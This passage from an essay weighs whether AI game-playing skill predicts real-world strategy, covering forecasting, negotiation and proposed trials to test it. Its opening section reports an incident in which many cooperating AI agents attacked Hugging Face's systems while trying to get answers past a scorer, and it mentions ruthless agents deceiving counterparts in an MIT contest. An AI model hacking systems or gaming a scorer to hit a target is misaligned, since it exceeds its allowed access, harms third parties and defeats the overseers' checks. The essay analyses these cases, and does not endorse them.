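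The effort was much less impressive as strategy. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they spent days on this nonexistent obstacle. The attack gave them access to Hugging Face's systems but little that helped with the scorer, and activity fell sharply once many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs. Models playing Pokémon made the same kind of mistake when they trusted false notes.

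The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can pursue a shared goal for days without human direction, which matters for Karnofsky's argument about large numbers of cooperating copies. It is much weaker evidence of long-range planning, partly because hacking gives quick feedback. An attempt soon works or fails, and Barak and Edelman already expect AI systems to do well at tasks of that kind.

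The operation also shows that game scores can be poor predictors of behaviour elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, and its scores that month on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games gave little reason to expect an operation on this scale. The agents' numbers and persistence made up for much of the judgement they lacked.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and call their answers preliminary. There was also no human team with the same aim and resources to compare against, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from skill and how much from having 700 agents.

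### Trust, and people with AI tools

Outside a game, a plan usually has no effect until other people accept it. Telling the Future suggests that producing accurate forecasts may be easier than working out how decision-makers should use them. AI forecasters have an advantage here because they can explain their reasoning in full. Some organisations already pay for AI forecasting. Mantic gives a large American company scenarios for regulation in its industry, and has worked for the British government.

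Trust also depends on how a system behaves. The ruthless agents in the MIT contest lost deals because the other side walked away, and a company whose agent deceived its suppliers would presumably lose deals for the same reason for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people who use AI systems to keep up with the systems at forecasting. People took third and fourth place in the Metaculus Cup, but the contest can't test this prediction because the best human forecasters already use AI for research, so a human entry may be the joint work of a person and an AI system. Dan Schwarz, the co-founder of FutureSearch, says his company's own superforecaster knows the systems will surpass him.

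If help from AI closes the gap, it will do so only for people who have that help. Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate the prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for ordinary traders without expensive tools. He also worries that Russia or China may have better systems. In that case, whoever had the best AI would have the strategic advantage, whether or not people were in charge of it.

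### Trials that would decide it

The most direct test of whether skill at games is general would be to train one copy of a model on games and another on an equal amount of mathematics, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues did, then compare how well they forecast events and bargain with people. If the game-trained copy did no better, that would be evidence against the idea that games teach strategic skill.

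Conditional forecasts need a different test because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Randomised experiments avoid this problem, so models and superforecasters could predict the results of policy trials before publication. This would show which are better at predicting the effects of an action. Metaculus already continually tests major models on live questions with a standard prompt, and could add questions of this kind.

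The hardest premise to test is that nothing other than skill limits the result, and testing it needs a long trial in real organisations. Such a trial could randomly assign purchasing managers at many firms to three equal groups. The first would work as usual, the second would work with a model, and in the third a model would negotiate while the manager could only veto its deals. Before the start, the organisers would choose measures such as total spending after a year, the number of broken contracts and the share of suppliers who stayed. They would also tell the suppliers about the models and pay them for any weakness they found.

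Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 400 managers in each group, while detecting half a standard deviation would take about 64. Using several models would also show whether, among models of equal general ability, those with better game scores got better deals. If they didn't, a firm choosing a negotiating agent could ignore the game scores.
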